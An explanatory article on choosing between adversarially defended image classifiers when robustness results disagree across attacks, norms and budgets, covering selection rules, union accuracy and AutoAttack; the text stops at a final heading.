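# Choosing between defended classifiers when robustness results are mixed

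## What defended classifiers are and why their results can be mixed

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A defended classifier is one that its developers have trained or modified to stay accurate when someone deliberately alters the picture to cause a mistake. Researchers test defended classifiers by attacking them, and the results are often mixed, with one classifier doing better against some attacks or sizes of alteration and another doing better against others. Choosing between them then requires a selection rule, which is a stated procedure for picking a classifier from a table of results. Two reasonable rules can lead to different choices from the same table.

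The most familiar altered picture comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They changed the colour values of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, too little for a viewer to notice, and GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, changed its answer. It now took a panda for a gibbon, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the case. To find the alteration, Goodfellow and his co-authors used the fast gradient sign method:

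x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and the method moves every value by the same small amount ε in that direction. They explain that such small changes are enough because their effects add up. A unit that sums n inputs, with weights of average size m, shifts by εmn when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight. A picture has thousands of values, so the total shift can be large, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

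The same paper gave the first practical version of adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has altered during training. On handwritten digits it cut the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim as an optimisation problem with two levels:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

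The inner part looks for the permitted alteration δ that increases the loss L the most for the current network. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Each training step therefore attacks the current network and then trains it on the altered pictures. Developers have also tried other defences, such as combining predictions over many noisy copies of a picture. Two networks built on the same defence can behave quite differently, so each candidate in a comparison is a configuration, meaning a defence together with its settings, architecture and training checkpoint (the saved weights).

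### Threat models, budgets and accuracy

A classifier's accuracy under attack means little without a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says a threat model covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Knowledge alone can change the accuracy substantially. Mądry and colleagues tested one of their networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 50.0% when they used the network itself to create the altered pictures, and 64.2% when they used an independently trained copy with the same attack. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows the whole defence. Under that assumption, "threat model" usually refers to the alterations the attacker may make, defined by their kind and maximum size.

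The size of an alteration is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the whole alteration, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest alteration allowed in the stated norm. A budget of ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, the usual one for CIFAR-10, means that no pixel changes by more than 8 of 255 levels. A colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker can change every value in the picture at once.

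Budgets in different norms cannot be compared by size alone. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96, far over both of the other budgets. But the ℓ1 budget also allows changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids, such as moving twelve values from 0 to 1.

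Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness curve, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write as

ρ(ε) = (1/N) Σ 1[d(x) > ε]

For each of N images x, d(x) is the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. The curve's value at ε is the number of images with d(x) greater than ε.

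Clean accuracy is the point on this curve where the attacker's budget is zero. An attacker with no budget can only submit the original picture, and a picture that the classifier already gets wrong has d(x) = 0, so ρ(0) is the clean accuracy whatever the norm or the attack. A classifier's ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 curves therefore all start at the same height. From there each curve can only stay level or fall, because a larger budget permits everything a smaller one does, so clean accuracy is an upper limit on robust accuracy. The far end of the curve is also largely predictable, because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture plain grey, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

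A defence that makes a classifier more robust often lowers its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on ordinary MNIST digits and got 99.2% clean accuracy, which the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3 reduced to 6.4%. Their adversarially trained network had 98.8% clean accuracy and kept 95.6% under that attack. On CIFAR-10 the loss of clean accuracy was larger, from 95.2% for the ordinarily trained network to 87.3% for the adversarially trained one. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur and how serious errors are. Carlini and colleagues allow that where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

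### An attack is a search

Computing d(x) exactly is usually infeasible for networks of realistic size. An attack searches for a fooling input but may miss one that exists. The common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small gradient steps and returns the picture to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the permitted set. Mądry and colleagues ran several attacks with full access on one CIFAR-10 network, under the same threat model with a budget of 8 levels. The one-step method left 56.1% of pictures correctly classified, PGD with seven steps 50.0%, PGD with twenty steps 45.8%, and a variant with a different loss function 46.8%. The network's true robust accuracy on those pictures is therefore at most 45.8%, but these results don't establish a lower bound.

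Measured robust accuracy is thus an upper estimate, and the true figure can be far lower. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-tested a defence that feeds a network noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its internal layers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it had 88.9% clean accuracy and 61.8% under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. The random noise and the combining step made the gradients a poor guide for gradient-based attacks. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked a version that took a plain average of the layers, averaged the gradients over many random draws, ran more steps and tested the resulting pictures on the real defence. Its accuracy fell to 10.9%. They used only 100 test pictures, but sampling error cannot account for a drop of fifty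 points. Overestimates are common. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested over 50 published classifiers and, in all but one case, got lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

The estimate of robust accuracy is an upper bound only if the attack stays within its budget. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, it did not. Their code ran several attack stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output, so k stages could change an image by up to k times 8/255, and the reported accuracies were too low. For the corrected version, they saved the altered images to disk and checked them with a separate script. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof, and Carlini and colleagues note that current proof methods often work only on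 networks designed for them.

### Three sources of mixed results

Results can be mixed because several attacks search the same threat model, or because the tests use different threat models or budgets.

One way results can be mixed is that different attacks under the same threat model favor different classifiers. Suppose attack X fools classifier A on two pictures out of ten, and attack Y fools it on four, including the same two. Classifier B loses three pictures to X and three different ones to Y. A is ahead under X, by eight to seven, and B is ahead under Y, by seven to six. But a real attacker can run both attacks and keep whatever works. The share of inputs that stay correct under every attack in the set is called the union accuracy, and here it is six out of ten for A and four out of ten for B. Carlini and colleagues recommend it for this situation and don't consider it useful to say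 that A wins on X while B wins on Y. They add that in practice union accuracy is often very close to accuracy under the single worst attack, so this invented example exaggerates the gap between these two figures.

This kind of disagreement comes from measurement. Each classifier has one true robust accuracy for a given threat model and budget. X and Y both overestimate it, and the merged count is the tighter estimate. A perfect attack would remove the disagreement. With imperfect attacks, merging ranks the classifiers fairly only if both have been attacked about equally thoroughly. The defence that Zhang and colleagues re-tested would have compared well on the AutoAttack figure alone, but an evaluator who attacked it thoroughly and ran only stock attacks on its rivals could underrate it relative to them.

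Results can also be mixed because the tests use different threat models, and even perfect attacks would not remove this kind of conflict. Scionis and colleagues tested two networks of the same architecture from the same research group, one trained against ℓ∞ changes and the other against ℓ2 changes. The ℓ∞-trained network led by 57.4% to 44.0% at 8/255 in ℓ∞, but trailed by 65.3% to 77.1% at 0.5 in ℓ2. Both rankings can be correct, because they apply to different limits on what the attacker may do. There is also reason to expect such conflicts to last. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting robustness to one type of alteration must trade off against robustness to another. The proof does not cover image classifiers in general, but they found similar trade-offs in trained networks.

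One can also merge results across norms, counting a picture as safe only if it survives every kind of change. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) does this for CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, and reports 47.0% for its training method, compared with 40.6% for earlier ones. The arithmetic is the same as for attacks X and Y, but merging across norms creates a new and larger threat model, in which the attacker may pick the norm. The three budgets determine how much each norm counts. If the ℓ1 budget were doubled, for example, ℓ1 weaknesses would decide more of the total. Someone has to choose these budgets, and developing better attacks won't determine what they should be.

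Results can also be mixed across budgets within one norm. Two robustness curves can cross, so that one configuration leads at small budgets and the other at large ones, and both orders can be true. Of the two MNIST networks, the ordinary one leads at a budget of zero but does much worse at 0.3. Crossings also occur between defences. Scionis and colleagues plot two CIFAR-10 defences under ℓ2 changes, and their order reverses somewhere beyond the usual budget of 0.5.

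### Dominance

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure in the table and better on at least one. A buyer who cares only about those measures can discard any dominated configuration without losing anything, and needs a selection rule only to choose among the rest. If clean accuracy is one of the measures, neither MNIST network dominates the other, because the ordinary network is ahead on clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Most people expecting attacks would readily choose the other network, applying a simple rule that 89 points of accuracy under attack matter more than 0.4 points of clean accuracy.

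Whether one classifier dominates another depends on which norms the table includes. Scionis and colleagues compare a network trained against ℓ∞ changes alone with one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. In ℓ∞, the second network's curve lies entirely below the first's, and at 8/255 it scores 36.0% to the first's 66.7%. It also trails in ℓ2 at 0.5, by 58.9% to 62.7%. Judged on these two norms alone, the second network would be ruled out. But at an ℓ1 budget of 12 it scores 40.3% to the first's 7.8%, so neither network dominates when ℓ1 is included.

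The results also depend on the attacks, since the entries are upper estimates. Scionis and colleagues use the ℓ∞ comparison to show how an evaluator can save effort. They attacked the ℓ∞-trained network with their full limit of 12,000 queries (passes through the network). After only 4,000 queries, the other network's curve was already lower everywhere. Since further searching can only lower a curve, they reject that network without running the remaining 8,000 queries. This argument is sound for their pool of attacks and query limit, but an attack from outside the pool could also lower the ℓ∞-trained network's curve. Their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, the type that gave misleading results for the defence in Zhang and colleagues' re-test.

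## Selection rules that choose different winners from one table

The table below compares three invented configurations, none of which dominates another. The entries are percentages chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each robust accuracy is for one attack at one fixed budget in the stated norm. We assume for now that these accuracies are exact, so no better attack could lower them.

| Configuration | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
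|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 85 | 42 | 55 | 35 |
| C | 80 | 38 | 50 | 40 |

A has the highest clean, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy, but its accuracy drops sharply under ℓ1. C has the highest ℓ1 accuracy and the lowest on the other three measures. B is second on all four, and neither A nor C dominates it because each scores below B on at least one measure.

Carlini and colleagues say it is "not meaningful" to compare a defence against ℓ∞ changes with one against ℓ0 changes, because the threat models differ. That seems right as a point about which defence is more robust in general. But a buyer who can install only one classifier and expects more than one kind of attack has to weigh the table's columns against each other somehow.

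### Five rules and their results

The clean accuracy of configuration m is c(m), and its robust accuracy under attack i is rᵢ(m). The number of attacks is k, which is three here.

| Rule | Score | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks won | number of attacks i on which rᵢ(m) is the highest | 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Mean over attacks | (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ(m) | 40 | 44 | 42.7 | B |
| Worst attack | minᵢ rᵢ(m) | 10 | 35 | 38 | C |
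| Largest regret (lower is better) | maxᵢ [best rᵢ in the table − rᵢ(m)] | 30 | 8 | 12 | B |
| Clean-accuracy floor of 90 | c(m) ≥ 90 | passes | fails | fails | A |

Regret is how far a configuration falls short of the best available one on a given attack. The best figures in the three attack columns are 50, 60 and 40. B's regrets are 8, 5 and 5 points, so its largest is 8. A has no regret under ℓ∞ or ℓ2 but 30 points under ℓ1, and C's regrets are 12, 10 and 0.

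### What the rules assume about the attacker

Choosing the classifier that wins under the most norms ignores the size of each win. A beats B by 8 points in ℓ∞ and 5 in ℓ2 but loses by 25 in ℓ1, so A wins two to one. It would still win if its ℓ1 accuracy fell to zero. It is hard to think of an attacker who would justify this rule. It suits someone who wants the best chance of having the most accurate classifier against a randomly chosen attack, and who doesn't mind how badly that classifier does when it isn't the best.

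Benchmark designers often use a refinement called the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over the tests. A beats both rivals on two attacks and neither on ℓ1, so it scores 67%, against 50% for B and 33% for C. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats the tests in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. It calls a rule ordinal if the rule uses only each test's ranking, and cardinal if the sizes of the scores matter. Counting wins, the mean win rate and pairwise majority are all ordinal. Under pairwise majority, one model beats another if it is ahead on more tests, and A beats both B and C under this rule too.

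The mean is cardinal, so it depends on the size of the scores and not only on their order. Machine-learning benchmarks mostly rank systems by their average score, which follows what *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) calls "unspoken utilitarian principles". *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) makes the principle explicit for attacks. If the defender knows how often the attacker uses each attack, the relevant error is the average of the errors on each attack, weighted by those frequencies. Anyone who uses an unweighted mean therefore assumes that the attacker uses each of the three attacks a third of the time, whichever classifier is being attacked.

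Which classifier has the highest mean depends on those weights. If ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks are equally common, A has the highest mean when ℓ1 attacks make up less than about 21% of the total, B does from there to about 47%, and C does above that. An evaluator can also change the weights by accident. Adding a second ℓ1 attack that gives the same results as the first raises the weight of ℓ1 to a half, and C then leads B by 42 to 41.75. Carlini and colleagues advise against running many nearly identical attacks because the extra ones reveal little. The extra attacks can also change the winner under a mean, whereas duplicating a column doesn't change the worst-attack score or the largest regret.

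The worst-attack rule corresponds to an attacker who knows which norm a configuration handles worst and uses it on every input. Dai and colleagues also define this version, as the largest error over the set of attacks. It fits the usual security assumption that the attacker knows the whole defence. Its weakness is that a single column can determine the choice. Adding a very strong fourth attack that leaves A, B and C with 5%, 4% and 3% makes the rule select A by one point, even though A trails B by 25 points under ℓ1.

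In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) called the worst-case rule "utterly untenable" in this form. His example is a person deciding whether to replace a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit either way. Using the old one costs 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Someone who minimises the worst-case loss buys a new ladder however many tests suggest the old one is sound. The rule has the same problem in the four-attack table. Only A guarantees 5%, so the rule would still choose A given strong but inconclusive evidence that the attacker is using ℓ1.

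Puppe and Schlag (2006) address a related objection, that the rule depends on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They start from axioms by the mathematician John Milnor, whose *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared criteria for such decisions. Only the worst-case rule satisfies the axioms when the possible payoffs in different states overlap. If some states always have lower payoffs than all the others, ignoring those states is also consistent with the axioms. The fourth attack is such a state, since its figures run from 3 to 5 and no other entry is below 10. If it is ignored, C is again the choice.

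The worst-attack choice also depends on the budgets. If a smaller ℓ1 budget raised every configuration's ℓ1 accuracy by 20 points, the three minimums would be 30, 42 and 38, and B would replace C. The gaps between configurations would stay the same, so the regrets and the order of the means would not change.

Regret requires no assumption about how often each attack occurs. Savage defined it as the difference between what a person could have obtained by knowing the true state and what their choice yields in that state. He preferred the word "loss", because "regret" suggests that the person later learns the true state. The TU Delft *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule to elected officials, who may have to justify a decision afterwards, as a security manager may too. The rule still selects B when the table includes the very strong fourth attack, because the three configurations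 differ by at most two points under that attack. Dai and colleagues divide by the best available accuracy instead of subtracting from it, and call the result the competitiveness ratio.

The same slides describe economist Leonid Hurwicz's compromise rule, which scores each option as α times its best result plus (1−α) times its worst. On the constructed table, C wins for α up to 0.375, B wins between 0.375 and about 0.83, and A wins above that. A buyer facing a deliberate attacker has little reason to set α high.

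A clean-accuracy floor makes sense if most inputs are unaltered, or if a product is unusable below some level of accuracy. It often leaves more than one model, so the buyer needs a second rule. A floor of 85% leaves A and B, and a floor of 80% leaves all three. If the buyer then applies the worst-attack rule, lowering the floor from 90% to 85% to 80% changes the choice from A to B to C. Floors can also apply to attacks. Dai and colleagues allow a separate error threshold for each attack, and a model must meet all of them. For instance, requiring at least 40% accuracy in ℓ∞ and 30% in ℓ1 leaves only B.

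### How often attacks occur

Four of the five rules ignore clean accuracy, and the floor ignores robust accuracy. A buyer can combine the two by estimating how often attacks happen. Suppose the attacker alters a share p of the inputs. The classifier gets the other inputs right at its clean rate and the altered ones at its robust rate, so

expected accuracy = (1−p) · clean + p · robust.

Take two configurations, one ahead by Δc points on clean accuracy and the other by Δr points on robust accuracy. Their expected accuracies are equal when (1−p)Δc = pΔr, which gives

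p* = Δc / (Δc + Δr).

Robust accuracy depends on the attacker. If it is the mean over the three attacks, A is 9 points better than B on clean accuracy and 4 points worse on robust accuracy. A is then the better choice if less than 9/13 (about 69%) of all inputs are attacked, and B is better above that share. C is never the best choice because B is more accurate on both measures.

Against an attacker who exploits each configuration's weakest point, A trails B by 25 points on robust accuracy, and the break-even share falls to 9/34, or about 0.26. B leads C by 5 points on clean accuracy but trails it by 3 on robust accuracy, so C overtakes B at a share of 5/8, or about 0.63. If one input in ten is attacked, A still has the highest expected accuracy, at 85.6% to B's 80.0% and C's 75.8%.

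That result depends on p being the same whichever configuration is in use. A classifier with a known weakness may attract more attacks. If installing A raised the share of attacked inputs to 0.3 while B would have kept it at 0.1, A's expected accuracy would be 68.8%, below B's 80%. The formula also treats attacked inputs as a random sample and all errors as equally costly. A composite score with fixed weights for clean and robust accuracy relies on similar assumptions.

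### Union accuracy needs the individual results

The worst-attack rule assumes that the attacker uses one norm throughout. An attacker who can pick the norm separately for each picture is more dangerous, and the relevant figure is then union accuracy. Write sᵢ(x) = 1 if picture x stays correctly classified under attack i, and 0 otherwise. The two figures take the average and the minimum in opposite orders:

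worst attack = minᵢ (1/N) Σₓ sᵢ(x)

union = (1/N) Σₓ minᵢ sᵢ(x)

The table of percentages does not determine the union accuracy, though it does set limits. No configuration can survive all attacks on more pictures than it survives the worst one, so the minimum is an upper bound. For a lower bound, note that attack i fools the classifier on c − rᵢ of the pictures that it gets right without an attack. At worst these losses fall on different pictures, and then

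union ≥ Σᵢ rᵢ − (k−1)c, or zero if that is negative.

For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 alone, union accuracy is between 16% and 50% for A, 12% and 42% for B, and 8% and 38% for C. With ℓ1 included, the lower bound is zero for all three, and the upper bounds are 10% for A, 35% for B and 38% for C. Any order is possible, and even A could come first if its union accuracy were 10% and the other two were below that.

The same row in the table can give B a union accuracy of 35% or 0%, as an example with 100 pictures shows. In both cases, B classifies pictures 1 to 85 correctly when they are unaltered. If the 35 pictures that survive ℓ1 are all among the 42 that survive ℓ∞, and those 42 are all among the 55 that survive ℓ2, the union accuracy is 35%. If instead pictures 1 to 42 survive ℓ∞, 31 to 85 survive ℓ2, and 1 to 30 and 43 to 47 survive ℓ1, no picture survives all three, so the union accuracy is 0%.

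An evaluator can settle the matter by recording whether each attack succeeds on each picture. This takes almost no extra work once the attacks have run, but readers cannot recover these results from the published percentages. Carlini and colleagues' earlier remark that the union is usually close to the worst single attack concerned attacks on one threat model. It gives little assurance across norms, because different pictures may well be vulnerable to different kinds of change.

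### Adding a configuration that nobody chooses

Suppose another team submits configuration D, with 82% clean accuracy, 20% in ℓ∞, 30% in ℓ2 and 60% in ℓ1. The best ℓ1 figure rises from 40 to 60, which adds 20 points to the ℓ1 regret of each earlier configuration. The largest regrets are now 50 for A, 25 for B, 20 for C and 30 for D. The regret rule now selects C instead of B, although D is not selected and the results for B and C have not changed.

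Savage discusses this objection, which he credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff. He likens the rule to a customer who learns that the butcher has geese and therefore asks for duck instead of chicken. Savage accepts that a rule with this property cannot claim to find the best option, but replies that nobody claims it does. He regards it as a rule of thumb for cases where probabilities are too vague to use, and finds it most acceptable when the largest loss it permits is small compared with what the alternatives risk. By that standard, the case for the rule was fair when it chose B, whose largest loss was 8 points against A's 30, but is weak when it chooses C, whose largest loss is 20 points against B's 25.

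Savage finds the switch from B to C natural in one setting, a group decision. Suppose three engineers are each convinced that a different attack is coming. Before D arrives, the one who expects ℓ1 gives up 5 points by agreeing to B. After D arrives, that engineer gives up 25 points with B and 20 with C, while the other two give up 12 and 10 with C. Moving to C is a defensible compromise among the three, but it is much harder to defend as a judgement on whether B or C is the better classifier.

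The mean and the worst-attack score use only a configuration's own row, so new entries cannot reorder the old ones. The mean win rate is even more sensitive to new entries than regret is. For example, B replaces A at the top if we add two configurations with rows 84/30/40/20 and 83/31/41/21, which no buyer would consider because B beats them on every measure. Both score below A, B and C in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but above A in ℓ1. On each attack, B now beats three of its four rivals, a win rate of 75%, while A and C have 67%. Dominated configurations like these cannot affect the regret rule, because they never raise the best figure in a column.

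Such reversals also occur in real benchmarks. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on 57 exam subjects by combining accuracy, response time and answer length. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a case where adding one model changed the order of two others under an average of ranks, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. On world history, adding Llama-2 to fifteen more accurate models moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

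These rankings violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the economist Kenneth Arrow's version, as *Beyond Arrow* states it, the overall comparison of two candidates may depend only on how each voter compares those two. Arrow's 1950 theorem considers rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent overall ranking. It shows that no such rule can satisfy independence, follow unanimous preferences and avoid giving a single voter control of the outcome. Chernoff's complaint is slightly different because it concerns a change in the list of candidates, but the cause is similar, in that the comparison of B with C depends on a third configuration.

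Arrow's theorem does not rule out the mean or the worst-attack score, because these use the percentages as well as the rankings. But both assume that a point of accuracy under ℓ∞ is comparable with a point under ℓ1. A buyer who rejects that assumption is limited to ordinal rules, to which Arrow's theorem applies. Pairwise majority, for example, satisfies independence but can produce a cycle, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The same paper searched for cycles and reports them in 51 of the 57 subjects. They are much rarer across the full set of comparisons, where pairwise majority gave a consistent order in about 94% of cases.

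The order of the models is more likely to be consistent when the measures agree. It was always consistent with three accuracy measures, but only 81% of the time with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. Attacks within one norm probably behave like the three accuracy measures, and attacks across norms like the mixed set, though the study didn't test attacks. When there is a cycle, the paper suggests reporting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it, then choosing from that group by the buyer's main priority.

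Developers can also influence a ranking by training on the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* measures how many tests a developer would have to train a given model on to rank it first. On a suite of 24 language tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under the mean score and 12 under pairwise majority. The mean win rate was therefore the hardest to manipulate in this way, although adding candidates can easily change its ranking. The calculation assumes that training on one test leaves the model's other results unchanged, which is doubtful for defended classifiers because training against one norm often lowers accuracy under another.

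### Drawing a configuration at random

A buyer can choose a configuration at random for each input. Savage credits the statistician Abraham Wald with pointing out that a coin flip adds to the available options. In his simplest example, an even bet of one unit, betting and declining can each leave a regret of 1, but letting a fair coin decide keeps the expected regret at one half whether the bet would win or lose. Randomising can therefore improve a worst case. It cannot improve an average over known attack frequencies, because the result is a weighted average of the configurations' scores, which can't exceed the best one.

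If the system uses B with probability q and C with probability 1−q, its expected accuracy is 38+4q under ℓ∞, 50+5q under ℓ2 and 40−5q under ℓ1. Raising q increases accuracy under ℓ∞ and reduces it under ℓ1, so worst-case accuracy is highest when the two are equal, at q = 2/9. Expected accuracy is then about 38.9% under both attacks and higher under ℓ2, compared with a worst case of 38% for C alone.

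No other mixture does better, because an attacker who uses ℓ∞ with probability 5/9 and ℓ1 with probability 4/9 limits B and C to 38.9% each and A to 32.2%. D would get 37.8% against the same attacker, so adding it does not change the best mixture.

Under the regret rule, by contrast, adding a configuration can change the choice among the original ones. Savage's full version of the rule allows random draws. For A, B and C, it recommends choosing A with probability 1/11 and B otherwise, which lowers the largest expected regret from 8 to about 7.3. When D is added, it recommends C with probability 15/19 and D with probability 4/19, so A and B both drop out. Savage also had a more general reservation, that the rule ignores beliefs about which outcomes are likely. For an even bet on whether car engines would be obsolete by 1970, it recommends a coin flip, although most people at the time had a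 firm opinion. A buyer who knows reasonably well which attacks are likely would do better to use that knowledge in a weighted mean.

The 38.9% guarantee holds only if the attacker commits to one attack type for all inputs without seeing which configuration was drawn. It still holds if the attacker knows the probabilities. But an attacker who sees which configuration is running can use ℓ1 against B and ℓ∞ against C, which lowers expected accuracy to 37.3%, below what C achieves alone. The guarantee also fails if the attacker can choose the norm separately for each image. Expected accuracy then depends on the per-image results, as union accuracy does.

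Keeping the draw secret is also difficult in practice. Carlini and colleagues accept randomness as a legitimate secret if the system draws it afresh for each input and its distribution is public. They also require that nobody can extract a secret by querying the system. A single draw kept for months probably fails that last requirement, because an attacker can look for pictures that B and C label differently and use them to tell which one is running. A fresh draw for each input avoids that weakness, but an attacker who is allowed to resubmit the same altered picture can keep trying until the draw selects the configuration it fools.

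## RobustBench: combining several attacks into one worst case

When several attacks all search the same threat model, a buyer doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each one. Union accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack, so a good score against a weak attack doesn't raise the classifier's union accuracy.

Croce and Hein's results show how much this can matter. They ran four attacks at 8/255 in ℓ∞ on two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with extra unlabelled pictures and the other with a method called adversarial interpolation training. The figures are the percentages of test pictures still classified correctly.

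| Attack | Extra-data network | Interpolation network |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 61.74 | 71.40 |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | 59.54 | 37.54 |
| FAB, targeted | 60.12 | 38.99 |
| Square Attack | 66.63 | 66.88 |
| All four merged | 59.53 | 36.45 |

When the four attacks are combined into one worst case, the interpolation network's accuracy is 23 points lower than the other network's. Counting wins would hide this gap, because each network wins on two attacks, and the interpolation network would lead three to two if clean accuracy were included (90.25% to 89.69%). Its 71.40% in the first row only means that the attack in that row was bad at finding adversarial examples.

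Averaging accuracy over the four attacks ranks the classifiers correctly here, but it gives the interpolation network 53.7%, about 17 points above the highest its robust accuracy could be. Adding more weak attacks would raise the average further, while the merged figure can only stay the same or fall. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) repeat a similar criticism of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark that reported average performance over attacks instead of the worst case.

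### Merging picture by picture

For example, a classifier might be tested on 20 pictures. Under attack X, it correctly classifies pictures 1 to 12. Under attack Y, it correctly classifies pictures 1 to 9 and 13 to 15. Its accuracy under each attack alone is 12 of 20, or 60%. It classifies only pictures 1 to 9 correctly under both attacks, so its worst-case accuracy is 9 of 20, or 45%.

Now suppose that X and Y fool a rival classifier on the same nine pictures, so it scores 55% under X, 55% under Y and 55% merged. The rival is dominated if we compare only the separate scores, because it is behind under both attacks, but it is the more robust of the two judging by these attacks combined. A table without the merged figure can therefore mislead even a buyer who only discards dominated entries.

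An evaluator can save time by running Y only on the 12 pictures that the classifier still gets right under X. Y then fools the classifier on three of them, leaving nine, as before. But this shortcut doesn't show how Y would have done alone.

For 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, combining the attacks lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points or less compared with the strongest single attack. The five largest reductions, from 0.65 to 2.17 points, were all for networks whose developers had reported robust accuracy between 57% and 69% but which scored between 27% and 37% under the combined attacks. Combining attacks seems most useful, and most needed by a buyer, when a defence has disrupted some of them.

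### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The four attacks in the table make up AutoAttack. The first two use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on that size. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget so that it can explore the whole permitted set, and it mixes a quarter of the previous movement into each new one.

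In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the previous check left the step size unchanged. After halving, it goes back to the best picture found so far and searches more finely around it.

The first APGD run uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, p is so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's answers don't change and it is no more robust. Croce and Hein found a published network with nearly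 vanishing gradients. APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% of pictures correctly classified, but the four attacks together left only 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

The second run therefore uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Write z for the output scores, y for the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores. Then

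DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The value is positive only when some wrong label scores higher than the correct one. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the value, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which picks one wrong label and tries to push its score above the correct label's. It repeats this for nine wrong labels, which is all of them on CIFAR-10.

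The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the network instead of the highest loss within the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat near the current picture, again for nine targets. The evaluator then counts only the changes that fit within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

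Combining attacks is useful because each one sometimes fails badly. Across the deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested, APGD with cross-entropy was at worst 89 points behind the best attack on the same network, Square Attack 70 points and FAB 59 points. The targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind. One network still classified 89.48% of pictures correctly under the cross-entropy attack, but none under the DLR attack.

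### Rules of the leaderboard

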